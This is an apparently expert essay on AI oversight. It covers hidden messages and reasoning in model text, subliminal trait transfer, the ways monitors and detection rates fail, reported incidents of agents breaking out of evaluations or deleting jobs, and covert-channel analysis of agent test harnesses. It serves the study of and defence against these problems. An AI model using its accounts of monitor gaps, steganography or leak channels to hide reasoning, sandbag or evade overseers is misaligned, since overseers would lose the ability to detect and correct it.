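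These results assume that the warden knows both distributions. Cachin warns that his model is only as good as its description of real data. For example, a string of random bits can hide an encrypted message perfectly, but no real warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. Evaluators have a different problem. They can collect as much of an AI model's writing as they like, but if they suspect the model of hiding messages, they can't be sure that any of it is a clean sample of P_C.

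### How much a choice of words can carry

Even with a perfect hiding method, the number of acceptable wordings limits how much information a text can hide. If the coding agent can word a sentence in k equally acceptable ways, its choice can distinguish at most k messages. Since n bits distinguish 2ⁿ messages, the choice carries at most log₂ k bits. For example, a choice among eight wordings carries at most 3 bits.

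When there are several choices, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. A report with 100 two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions and can carry at most 100 bits. Such a report could therefore hold a random 12-character password made from the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, which takes about 79 bits.

The limit is lower if ordinary writers prefer one of the options. Suppose they use one wording 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent that used each half the time would become detectable over many texts. If it keeps to the usual frequencies, each choice carries at most 0.47 bits, the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of a 90–10 choice. A hundred such choices carry at most 47 bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for certain mathematically simple kinds of text, a hiding method can get arbitrarily close to this limit without changing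 the frequencies.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers from Llama 2, a small model of that time. Its answers averaged 783 bits over about 1,270 characters for general instructions, and 521 bits over about 810 characters for mathematics questions. These figures are the most hidden information the answers could carry, on average, if the text keeps its usual frequencies. They include every choice the model made, even what to discuss. A reader can see that choice but can't tell whether the model had a hidden reason for it.

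Capacity is also only the most that a text could carry, so a text with room for 100 bits may carry none. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes mutual information, which measures how much the text does carry. It is the average amount by which seeing the text reduces uncertainty about the message. Even a very short message can matter, since one bit is enough to answer "is this a test?"

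### What paraphrasing removes

Postal censors used to reword telegrams in case they contained a code. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording carried a hidden message.

If an independent paraphraser makes every choice of wording afresh, without regard to the original, the new wording carries nothing from the writer. A partial rewrite is less effective. Suppose the paraphraser picks half of the 100 two-way wordings again at random, and the recipient can't tell which half. Some of the new picks will match the old ones by chance, so only a quarter of the wordings change. Each choice can then still carry about 0.19 bits, or 19 bits in total. (With a share p of wordings changed, the capacity of each is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).)

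Roger and Greenblatt built several methods of hiding information in text and had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, paraphrase the results. Some methods hid many bits in an answer, but after paraphrasing, almost always fewer than 2 bits per answer remained, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of math answers but lowered performance on general instructions by 8%.

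They concluded that hidden reasoning would be mostly useless at 3 bits per kilobyte. That seems right for reasoning, which needs many intermediate results close together. But a model could still leak the 79-bit password at that rate in about 26 kilobytes of text, and an agent's transcript can be much longer than that. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested short answers from models that are now old. They also acknowledge that advanced models might find hiding methods that people would not think of.

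Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text, so it also keeps any information hidden in that meaning. If an agent hides a message in its choice of example, a faithful paraphraser will preserve the example. Roger and Greenblatt describe two further problems. A paraphraser may detect a suspicious choice but be unable to replace it, as with a large prime number in a cryptographic program. It may also not understand the text well enough to change it safely. In computer code, for example, swapping two commands may make no difference or may break the program. A weaker paraphraser is less likely to understand a hidden message and copy it, but more likely to have these two problems.

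Evaluators can also use paraphrasing to test for hidden reasoning without having to find the code. If a model uses the exact wording of its reasoning to work out an answer, rewording that reasoning partway through should make its answers worse. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 study in which rewording did not make answers worse on mathematics and logic problems, and infer that models of the time were unlikely to be hiding reasoning on such problems. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the paraphraser may have damaged the text. The test also would not reveal a message meant for someone else, since losing it would not affect the model's own answers.

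### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. They filter out anything they don't want the student to learn and assume the remaining text is free of it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this assumption can be wrong even when nobody is trying to hide a message, an effect they called subliminal learning.

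Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree and had it produce purely numerical data, with no references to the favourite. They trained a student model on the numbers. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed through code. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

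Nobody could have read the preference for owls in the numbers. The researchers found it only by training students on both kinds of data and comparing them with the control students. The filter worked as designed, but it checked only for references to the trait. Calling data "filtered" therefore supports the claim that it contains no recognisable mention of a trait, but not the claim that a student trained on it will lack that trait.

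Researchers can now partly explain this transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced most of it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that a student trained on numbers the instructed model generates learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

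This would also explain why the original study found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Different models represent cats differently, so a shift that makes one model like cats may not do so in another. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They trained many students under various settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

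| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the bottom row has 774 such students, well above the 229 that chance would rarely exceed. The increases are small, though, and the medians include only students that beat the controls. The experiments also used small models without chat training. A developer who uses an unrelated teacher greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

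It is less clear how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is fragile. LoRA is a training method that uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights alone. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, and in 12.9% when tested with none.

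Tang and colleagues observed transfer after training a whole model, so the claim in the title seems too strong. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks tested, but on a summarising task a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. So a failed transfer in one set-up is poor evidence about another. Developers can train a student model on the data and compare it with a control, as the original researchers did, but they still have to decide which traits to test for.

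That is one reason to record where data came from as well as what it contains. According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data. They studied simple traits and say that complex ones need more research.

### Whether current models can hide information on purpose

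Deliberately hiding information takes more skill than the owl-loving teacher's unintentional signaling. How much more depends on whether the model has to hide a finished message or the thinking that leads to an answer. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared the two in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. Their models had to answer an ordinary question while encoding a series of values in the answer. Sometimes the prompt supplied the values, and sometimes the model had to work them out step by step as it wrote. Another model judged how suspicious each answer looked.

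With only instructions and examples, several of eight leading models could accurately hide supplied values in text without arousing suspicion. Almost none could do this with values they had to work out. The models usually got the first values in the series right and then did no better than guessing, probably because they could do the first steps without writing them out.

Training widened the gap between hiding supplied values and hidden reasoning, where the model has to work the values out itself. A mid-sized model rewarded for success learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. On hidden reasoning, its accuracy was only 69% after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained six models directly on correct examples, in 11 combinations of model and task. The models learned hidden reasoning in six of the 11 combinations, after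 2.4 to 20 times as much training as they needed to hide supplied values. In two of the five failures, the researchers stopped at only twice the training needed to hide supplied values, so those two are weak evidence that the model could never have learned.

One exception was a task that asked for several attempts at a packing problem, where the details of each attempt were largely arbitrary. Of nine models given instructions and examples, only GPT-5.5 managed hidden reasoning on this task. It got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything first. In a further experiment on this task, a large model learned to use a hiding method described in its prompt even though the researchers rewarded only the final answer. Schulz and colleagues point out that agents' transcripts are also full of arbitrary choices, such as the names a coding agent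 gives its variables.

The researchers consider their results reassuring overall, and there is a theoretical reason to agree. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next piece of text. If a problem needs enough steps in sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a reader has a chance to see them if the model can't disguise them. But the theory doesn't establish how many steps are enough for a particular model, and a stronger model may be able to do more steps without writing them down. The argument also doesn't cover short messages that need no working out, such as a password.

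These tests also don't establish the limit of what leading models can do. The researchers could train only models below the frontier, so they tested the leading ones using just instructions and examples. Claude models often refused to take part and are missing from most of the comparisons. Their refusals are evidence of how they behave in that test, but not of what they are able to do. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a model in public use.

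Some pairs of agents can come to share a secret through approved messages without agreeing on a code beforehand. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that the best pairs did this with 98.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, while some other pairs did no better than chance. Evaluators who assume that separate agents can't pass hidden information because they may have had no chance to agree on a code therefore need evidence about the particular models involved.

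### When a search finds nothing

Finding no hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none if the detector misses most of them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a text contains a hidden message. They use the detector from Cachin's limit at ε = 0.01, which catches 8% of such texts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If it doesn't flag the text, the chance of a hidden message falls only from 10% to 9.7%. A detector that caught 90%, with the same false-alarm rate, would lower it to 1.2%.

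Evaluators can measure how often a detector catches hidden information only when they already know the method used to hide it. The rate may be much lower for a method a model found itself.

Restricting how much information the output can carry avoids this problem, because the limit holds however skilled the model is. If an agent reports its findings on a form with ten yes-or-no boxes, its answers can carry at most 10 bits. Such a form would be useless for explaining a complicated repair. The limit also applies only if the recipient learns nothing else from the agent, including how long it took to fill in the form.

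## What a monitor is assumed to see

A monitor stops a harmful action only if it covers the activity, receives enough information to judge it, recognises the harm, and prompts a response before the damage is done. A test can measure just one of these steps and assume the other three, so a monitor that evaluators report catches 90% of harmful actions may stop fewer than nine in ten.

### Four parts of a detection rate

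Suppose the coding agent slips a weakness into the program it is repairing. The chance that the monitor stops it has four parts, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Part | Question | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the monitor read this part of the agent's activity? | 0.95 |
| Evidence | Does the monitor's input contain enough to reveal the weakness? | 0.90 |
| Recognition | Does the monitor flag it? | 0.90 |
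| Timely action | Does a person or program act on the flag before users install the software? | 0.95 |

The overall rate is the product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

27% of the harmful actions get through, even though every part looks high. In the earlier example of a monitor with a gap, coverage was 1 − q, and the 95% figure stood for the other three parts together.

The multiplication is valid only if evaluators measure all the parts on the same kind of case. If they measure recognition on blatant sabotage and coverage on everyday traffic, the product may be badly wrong for subtle sabotage. The parts don't have to be independent, because each one is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

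In a typical recognition test, evaluators give the monitor complete transcripts that contain known, visible harmful actions and count how many it flags. Coverage is therefore 100%, the evidence is always present, and nobody has to respond to the flags. The monitor in the table would score 90% on this test. Someone who mistook that score for the overall rate would expect the monitor to miss 10% of harmful actions, but it fails to stop nearly three times as many. Improving recognition to 100% would raise the overall rate only to 81%.

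Timely action is needed to prevent harm, but it doesn't matter when evaluators search old transcripts to find out how often something happened. The relevant figure is then the product of the first three parts, 77%. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a flag would give an upper limit of 0.39% on the rate, compared with 0.33% if the evaluators used the recognition rate alone.

An agent that misbehaves repeatedly gives the monitor several chances to stop it. With a 73% chance of stopping each of three attempts, the monitor would stop at least one of them 98% of the time if its failures were independent, but they often won't be. If the 5% gap in coverage comes from a tool that some agents use for everything, the monitor will miss those agents however often they try. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relies partly on repeated chances, arguing that a model that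 attacked at all would probably do so more than once.

### Anthropic's figures for its own monitors

That update describes Anthropic's main monitoring system, which is offline, meaning that it reviews records after the event. One Claude model reads what the agents write, and another also reads the input they receive. A second stage filters the resulting flags and passes the most worrying cases to researchers.

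Coverage varied widely by type of use. The first monitor read all extended-reasoning output from the most common agent software, but only 5% of other extended-reasoning output that showed signs of tool use. The second read 25% of exchanges in which common agents took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. If Anthropic samples each exchange independently, a 25% sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one exchange from a ten-exchange task, but only a 44% chance for a two-exchange task.

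The system did not cover training or most evaluations. That gap mattered in the summer, when Claude broke into outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its efforts to improve monitoring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

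A gap in coverage can also go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the use of classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. The classifiers were supposed to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on the contractors' chats. They therefore detected nothing in those chats, however well they performed in tests.

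In Anthropic's tests, recognition varied considerably with the material. The first monitor flagged 96% of a set of reasoning transcripts that staff had selected for stealthiness, but 72% of a set in which a model had been told to play a misaligned character. In some of the transcripts it missed, the character considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The second monitor did well on most test sets but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member found in a three-week exercise.

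Anthropic knew that its coverage had predictable gaps too. It argued that these were more like a fixed reduction in the detection rate than a weakness Mythos Preview would reliably exploit, because the model did not mention them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. In terms of the earlier example, Anthropic treated q as the value for an agent that finds a gap by accident. This is reasonable if the model didn't know about the gaps. But a model could know about a gap and not mention it, and a more capable successor might discover the gaps, so Anthropic has to make the argument again for each model.

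A flag also has to get through later filtering before a researcher sees it. The second monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and a filter at the next stage discarded 95% of those flags. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 10,000 flags, of which 500 would survive the filter. A further round of summarising reduced the remaining flags to about 30 cases a week for a researcher to review. When staff mixed five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise into a day's traffic, the filter surfaced four. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's detection rate runs from 28% to 99%, so the test can't distinguish a good filter from a poor one.

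The second stage also failed to surface two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, but the second left them out, probably because it concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. A test that checked only whether the monitor recognised the incidents would have counted both as successes. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on detection, and had not evaluated how well its staff investigated the cases they received.

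The system found several of the most important dangerous actions taken during the model's deployment, and some instances of dishonesty that nobody had detected in any other way. Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs involved dishonesty about overstepping its instructions, or attempts to make this harder to notice. This figure includes only detected cases, so the true rate would be below about 0.00026% if the monitors found 77% of such cases, and below 0.002% if they found only 10%. Both rates are small, but the detection rate is hardest to know for attempts to avoid notice.

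### An alarm from outside the evaluation

In the UK institute's July incident, the agents' transcripts recorded the invented identities and the malicious code. A monitor reading the transcripts would probably have easily recognised the problem, but nobody read them in time. General security monitoring raised the alarm instead.

That system monitored traffic leaving the machines. It had no information about whom an agent was deceiving or why, so it received only indirect evidence of the misconduct. The alert led staff to one malicious code change in one run. They found the rest over the following days by scanning all the transcripts with software and reading them by hand.

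Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, but the misconduct had already gone on for three days, which a response time measured from the alert would leave out. UK AISI accepts that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is introducing one. Vigilant outsiders also limited the damage, so the lack of real-world harm is poor evidence of how well the evaluators' safeguards worked.

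### Testing monitors on incidents they did not watch

Anthropic ran transcripts of the three incidents of its own that it had disclosed in July through several monitors to see which would have caught them. In the most encouraging result, Anthropic found that the live monitors it had since built caught the behaviour reliably. These monitors check an action before it runs, block it if necessary, end the task and alert a person.

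Because these monitors act before the harm, they improve timely action as well as recognition. But Anthropic built them in response to the same incidents it tested them on. The test is good evidence that the monitors would catch a repetition, but it doesn't show how they would perform on a different kind of escape or on a channel that nobody has thought of, and Anthropic gives no figure for either.

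The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agents had done anything wrong, because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would presumably have blocked a well-behaved agent on the same task. These blocks are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers can distinguish an attack on a real company from one on the intended target.

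Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, uses its own classifier to check each proposed action before it runs. The classifier would have stopped two of the three incidents, denying 66% and 55% of the agent's actions. In the third, which involved the unreleased research model, it would have denied only 7%. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had been instructed not to block. The classifier therefore failed to distinguish permitted hacking from hacking outside the exercise.

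The two product classifiers don't run during cyber evaluations because they would flag too much legitimate work, so they covered none of the actual incidents. Saying they "would have caught" an incident means only that they could have recognised it if they had been running. Anthropic's offline monitor would have caught two of the incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because it treated the model's description of its surroundings as accurate.

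A useful next test would mix harmful runs with ordinary hacking runs that stay within their limits, using cases that the monitors' designers had not seen. Evaluators would then learn how many ordinary runs the live monitors interrupt and how many harmful ones they stop. A monitor that interrupts too often may end up like the product classifiers, with good recognition but no coverage.

### Written reasoning as evidence

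Many of these monitors read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A model that plans to cheat may write down the plan before taking any harmful action. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a leading model in training commonly stated its intention to subvert a task. A second model, given simple instructions, was very effective at catching these cases from the first model's reasoning.

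Relying on a model's written reasoning means assuming that it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic's April update states that monitoring this reasoning is not in general a reliable way to detect whether a model is attempting something harmful. It defends a narrower claim, close to the theoretical argument about hidden reasoning, that work requiring many sequential steps should be visible in the text. A model might not need such work to decide to do a job slightly worse than it could, so the decision might never appear there.

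Anthropic found that replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the model was probably not using a hidden code in its wording on those problems. The model did benefit slightly from meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of reasoning. It can therefore do some useful computation that the text doesn't show, although Anthropic considers this computation much weaker than ordinary written reasoning.

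In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, but Anthropic notes that the test may be unrealistically hard, because the secret task is written in the model's instructions and can easily show up in its reasoning. The company also can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose. The monitor did not seem to need explicit discussion of the secret task, since it still flagged 97% of the transcripts after researchers removed such discussion from the reasoning.

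These figures come from cases where the model wrote at length, which Claude Opus 4.7 seldom did when it tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. A monitor that relied on reasoning would have had nothing to read for most of those attempts, so a high recognition rate would not have helped. The transcript also contained the tool calls, so a monitor that read both reasoning and tool calls would have been less affected.

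OpenAI finds it reassuring that current models have trouble controlling what they write in their reasoning, because a model with little control can't easily tailor that text for a monitor. The increase on SHADE-Arena is small, but it is a reason to measure this control again with each new model.

### When training can see the reasoning

The other assumption is that training has not rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks good. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the scoring program can read the reasoning and lowers the score when the model writes that it intends to cheat. The model can then improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. In the second case, the model still cheats, but the monitor no longer has the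 written evidence.

Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the grader's input. Like the offline machine's network connection, this channel was supposed to be closed but turned out to be open. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

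It was not the first such error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that the same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier fault had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, had also been exposed. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after it noticed the earlier Opus 4.6 fault.

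Anthropic later traced the leak to several misconfigurations in its training software. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and added technical measures against accidental exposure. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems, most of which may have been unrelated to reasoning.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure in 2026. Graders had seen the models' reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, two small models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT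 during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

The percentage of exposed episodes does not measure harm. Exposure in 8% of episodes could have almost no effect if the graders ignored the reasoning, or a larger effect if they consistently penalised certain statements. A before-and-after comparison would require training a version of the model without the error, which would be expensive for a leading model.

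Rewards can shape a model's reasoning even if the grader never sees it. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from earlier ones in turn. Anthropic says that some models far back in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could have inherited the habit even if nobody rewarded it again, so reports of monitoring results should describe the model's training history as well as the monitor.

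### METR's review of the case for low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this estimate by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the more limited kinds of misalignment that might remain.

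In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the models' training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

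One can consistently agree with a conclusion while doubting the method behind it. If an assessment would probably have come out as "low" even if the risk were higher, its result adds little evidence that the risk is low. METR's main other reason for believing the risk was low was that the models were not yet capable enough. In safety-case terms, METR found the inability argument more convincing than the control argument.

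Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. By April 2026, these methods had detected misalignment in every exercise but the latest. In that one, the audit missed a model that introduced flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, though the monitors flagged the behaviour. This offers some support for Anthropic's use of several layers of checks, but it also shows that an audit can miss behaviour that depends on stored data.

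The review was fairly lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. METR expects different terms for future work.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might be better at covert action than it believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Either possibility could undermine the main basis for METR's agreement. A more capable model would therefore need a new assessment even if its monitors and their scores on the old tests stayed the same.

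## How to list the channels a model could use

Monitors, sandboxes and network checks can only cover channels that somebody has thought of, so evaluators who want a more complete assumed set have to search for channels systematically. Computer security researchers took up this problem in the 1970s, when people began running other people's programs on shared machines and worried about where those programs might send their data.

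### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong output that the program has done its job badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

Lampson collected examples of possible leaks and sorted the channels into three categories. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The program's owner gets a copy of the bill, so the amount charged could encode some of the customer's data. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, a program can make the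 whole machine run slower or faster, and another program can detect the change.

For the coding agent, the temporary folder is a storage channel, the finished repair is a legitimate channel, and the time the agent takes is a covert channel. A message hidden in the agent's notes would travel through a legitimate channel, like the data hidden in Lampson's bill. An output that evaluators have approved could therefore still carry hidden information.

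The simplest way to confine a program is to stop it from calling any other program, which Lampson considered quite impractical. A looser rule allows such calls but requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. Under that rule, an agent's sandbox must also contain its sub-agents. Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into the remaining legitimate and covert channels, for instance by calculating the bill from published prices. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit how much a channel can carry, as with the form of ten yes-or-no boxes.

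These remedies all require a list of the channels. Lampson thought that an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of them, and that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples were all the possibilities he could think of. Later methods make the search more orderly, but they still don't guarantee that it finds every channel.

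### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Ten years later, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a step-by-step procedure in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983). It relies on the fact that two programs can exchange information only if one can change something that the other can observe.

The analyst first lists the shared resources, meaning anything that more than one program can read or change, and breaks each one into attributes. A file's attributes include its contents, its size and whether it is locked, and a program may be able to see one of these but not the others. The analyst then draws a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation the system offers, such as writing to a file or locking it. In each cell, the analyst writes R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

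The next step adds indirect flows. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of active users, and a second operation reads only that record. The record may depend on the password file, so the analyst also gives the second operation an R for the password file. In general, if one operation reads something that another modifies, the first gets an R for everything the other reads. The analyst repeats this step until it produces no new marks.

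Only attributes with both an R and an M can carry information from one program to another, so the analyst discards the rest. A storage channel then has to meet four criteria:

- The sender and the receiver have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can make the attribute change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- Something can start the exchange and keep the events in order.

A timing channel also needs a shared attribute and a way to start and order the exchange. In addition, both programs need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits. Two programs that take turns on one processor can meet these criteria, because one can vary the length of its turns while the other measures the delay. Kemmerer calculated that such a channel could carry at most about 6,400 bits per second under ideal conditions.

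The last criterion for a storage channel requires "imagination and insight", in Kemmerer's words, because the analyst has to construct a scenario in which the exchange works. This criterion is often easy to meet in AI tests. If one run leaves a file behind and the next run opens it, the order of the runs provides all the coordination needed, and neither agent has to intend the exchange.

Finally, the analyst rules out any remaining flows that duplicate a permitted channel, convey nothing useful, or have the same program as sender and receiver. The rest are potential covert channels. Kemmerer also reports using the method on a real network system, where it revealed channels that could typically carry 20 bits per second and, in the worst case, 5,000. The designers then changed the system to block or slow them.

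### A matrix for the coding agent

An AI test has too many operations to list in a short example, so the matrix below has a column for each party that might send or receive information.

Suppose every run of the coding agent starts with a fresh copy of the workspace. To save time, the runs share a package cache, which the grader also uses when it runs the hidden tests. Nobody restarts the machine between runs, so the clipboard keeps its contents. The machine's only link to the internet is the agent's search tool for programming documentation, which an outside company operates. The harness saves transcripts, and the grader saves its results, in a log folder that the agent can open.

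| Resource | This run | A later run | Grader | Monitor | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | R, M | r | R | r | r |
| Package cache | R, M | R | R | r | r |
| Search tool | R, M | R | r | r | R, M |
| Clipboard | R, M | R | r | r | r |
| Log folder | R, M | R | M, r | R | r |

A capital R means the party can read the resource directly, and a small r means it can learn about the resource only through something else. The table omits the later run's own changes because they can't affect an earlier run.

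The step for indirect flows added 12 marks, and now every party can learn something about every resource. For example, the search company can't open the workspace, but the agent can read a file there and put some of its text into a query. Deleting the workspace after each run doesn't fully separate the runs, because the agent may have copied some of its contents into the package cache.

The table fills up because the agent reads everything and writes to something that each of the other parties reads. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that agent software often adds each tool output to the text the model works from, so any output can influence all the model's later reasoning. The indirect marks are a useful warning against relying on one closed path, but they don't show which flows matter, so evaluators have to sort the flows by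 hand.

| Flow | Through | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run to the grader | Workspace files | Intended | The grader is supposed to score the repair |
| This run to the monitor | Log folder | Intended | The monitor is supposed to read the transcript |
| Outside world to this run | Search tool | Intended for documentation, otherwise unaccounted for | The results may include the published fix |
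| This run to itself | Clipboard | Harmless | The agent already has the information |
| This run to a later run | Search tool | Harmless if the company keeps no queries | A stored or published query could reach later agents |
| This run to a later run | Package cache, clipboard, log folder | Unaccounted for | The evaluators count the runs as separate |
| Grader to a later run | Log folder | Unaccounted for | The results may reveal which hidden tests failed |
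| This run to the grader | Package cache | Unaccounted for | The hidden tests may use software that the agent changed |
| This run to the outside world | Search tool | Unaccounted for | The evaluators thought of the tool only as a source of documents |

The search tool appears in three of these flows, in different categories, so a single entry for the tool would not be enough.

Whether a flow is harmless also depends on the claim the test supports. If the agent reads its own transcript during a run, its capability score is unlikely to be less valid. But the same flow needs attention in a control result, because the agent could learn what the monitor sees.

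### What the US government's guide adds

The US National Computer Security Center published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) for companies whose operating systems had to pass a government security evaluation. The guide defines a covert channel relative to a system's security policy, so a flow that breaks one policy may be permitted under another. Similarly, in AI testing, information passing from one run to the next invalidates a test that assumes the runs are separate, but a test of long-term memory requires it. Evaluators therefore can't decide which flows to allow until they have written down what they want to measure.

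Lampson was concerned with data getting out. Gligor applies the same analysis to information coming in, where an untrusted source influences a process that people rely on. Many errors in AI tests involve incoming information, such as a published fix that reaches the agent or an altered package that reaches the grader.

The guide also describes Gligor's comparison of a matrix based on the reference manuals for a version of Unix with an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Evaluators who work only from a harness's documentation should expect similar gaps, so they need to examine the code and the running machine. Supporting software deserves particular attention. In one carefully analysed system, the formal specifications left out much of the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging,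 which people had considered irrelevant to security but which could still contain channels. The log folder in the coding test is a similar case.

Automated searches of code or specifications tend to flag too much. One tool flagged 68 possible violations in a system, of which 14 were real covert channels. Another flagged 117 in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. Gligor therefore distinguishes potential channels from real ones, which are those the analyst can describe a working scenario for. This keeps the list manageable, but failing to think of a scenario is a weak reason to delete an entry, especially if the agent is more inventive than the analyst.

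For real channels, the guide recommends estimating the highest possible capacity. Other activity on a machine can reduce a channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but the estimate should ignore this reduction because that activity may be absent. Capacity limits from that period need care when applied to AI agents, because an agent may need to send only a short message. At 20 bits per second, the typical rate in Kemmerer's network system, the 79-bit password from the earlier example would take about four seconds to send.

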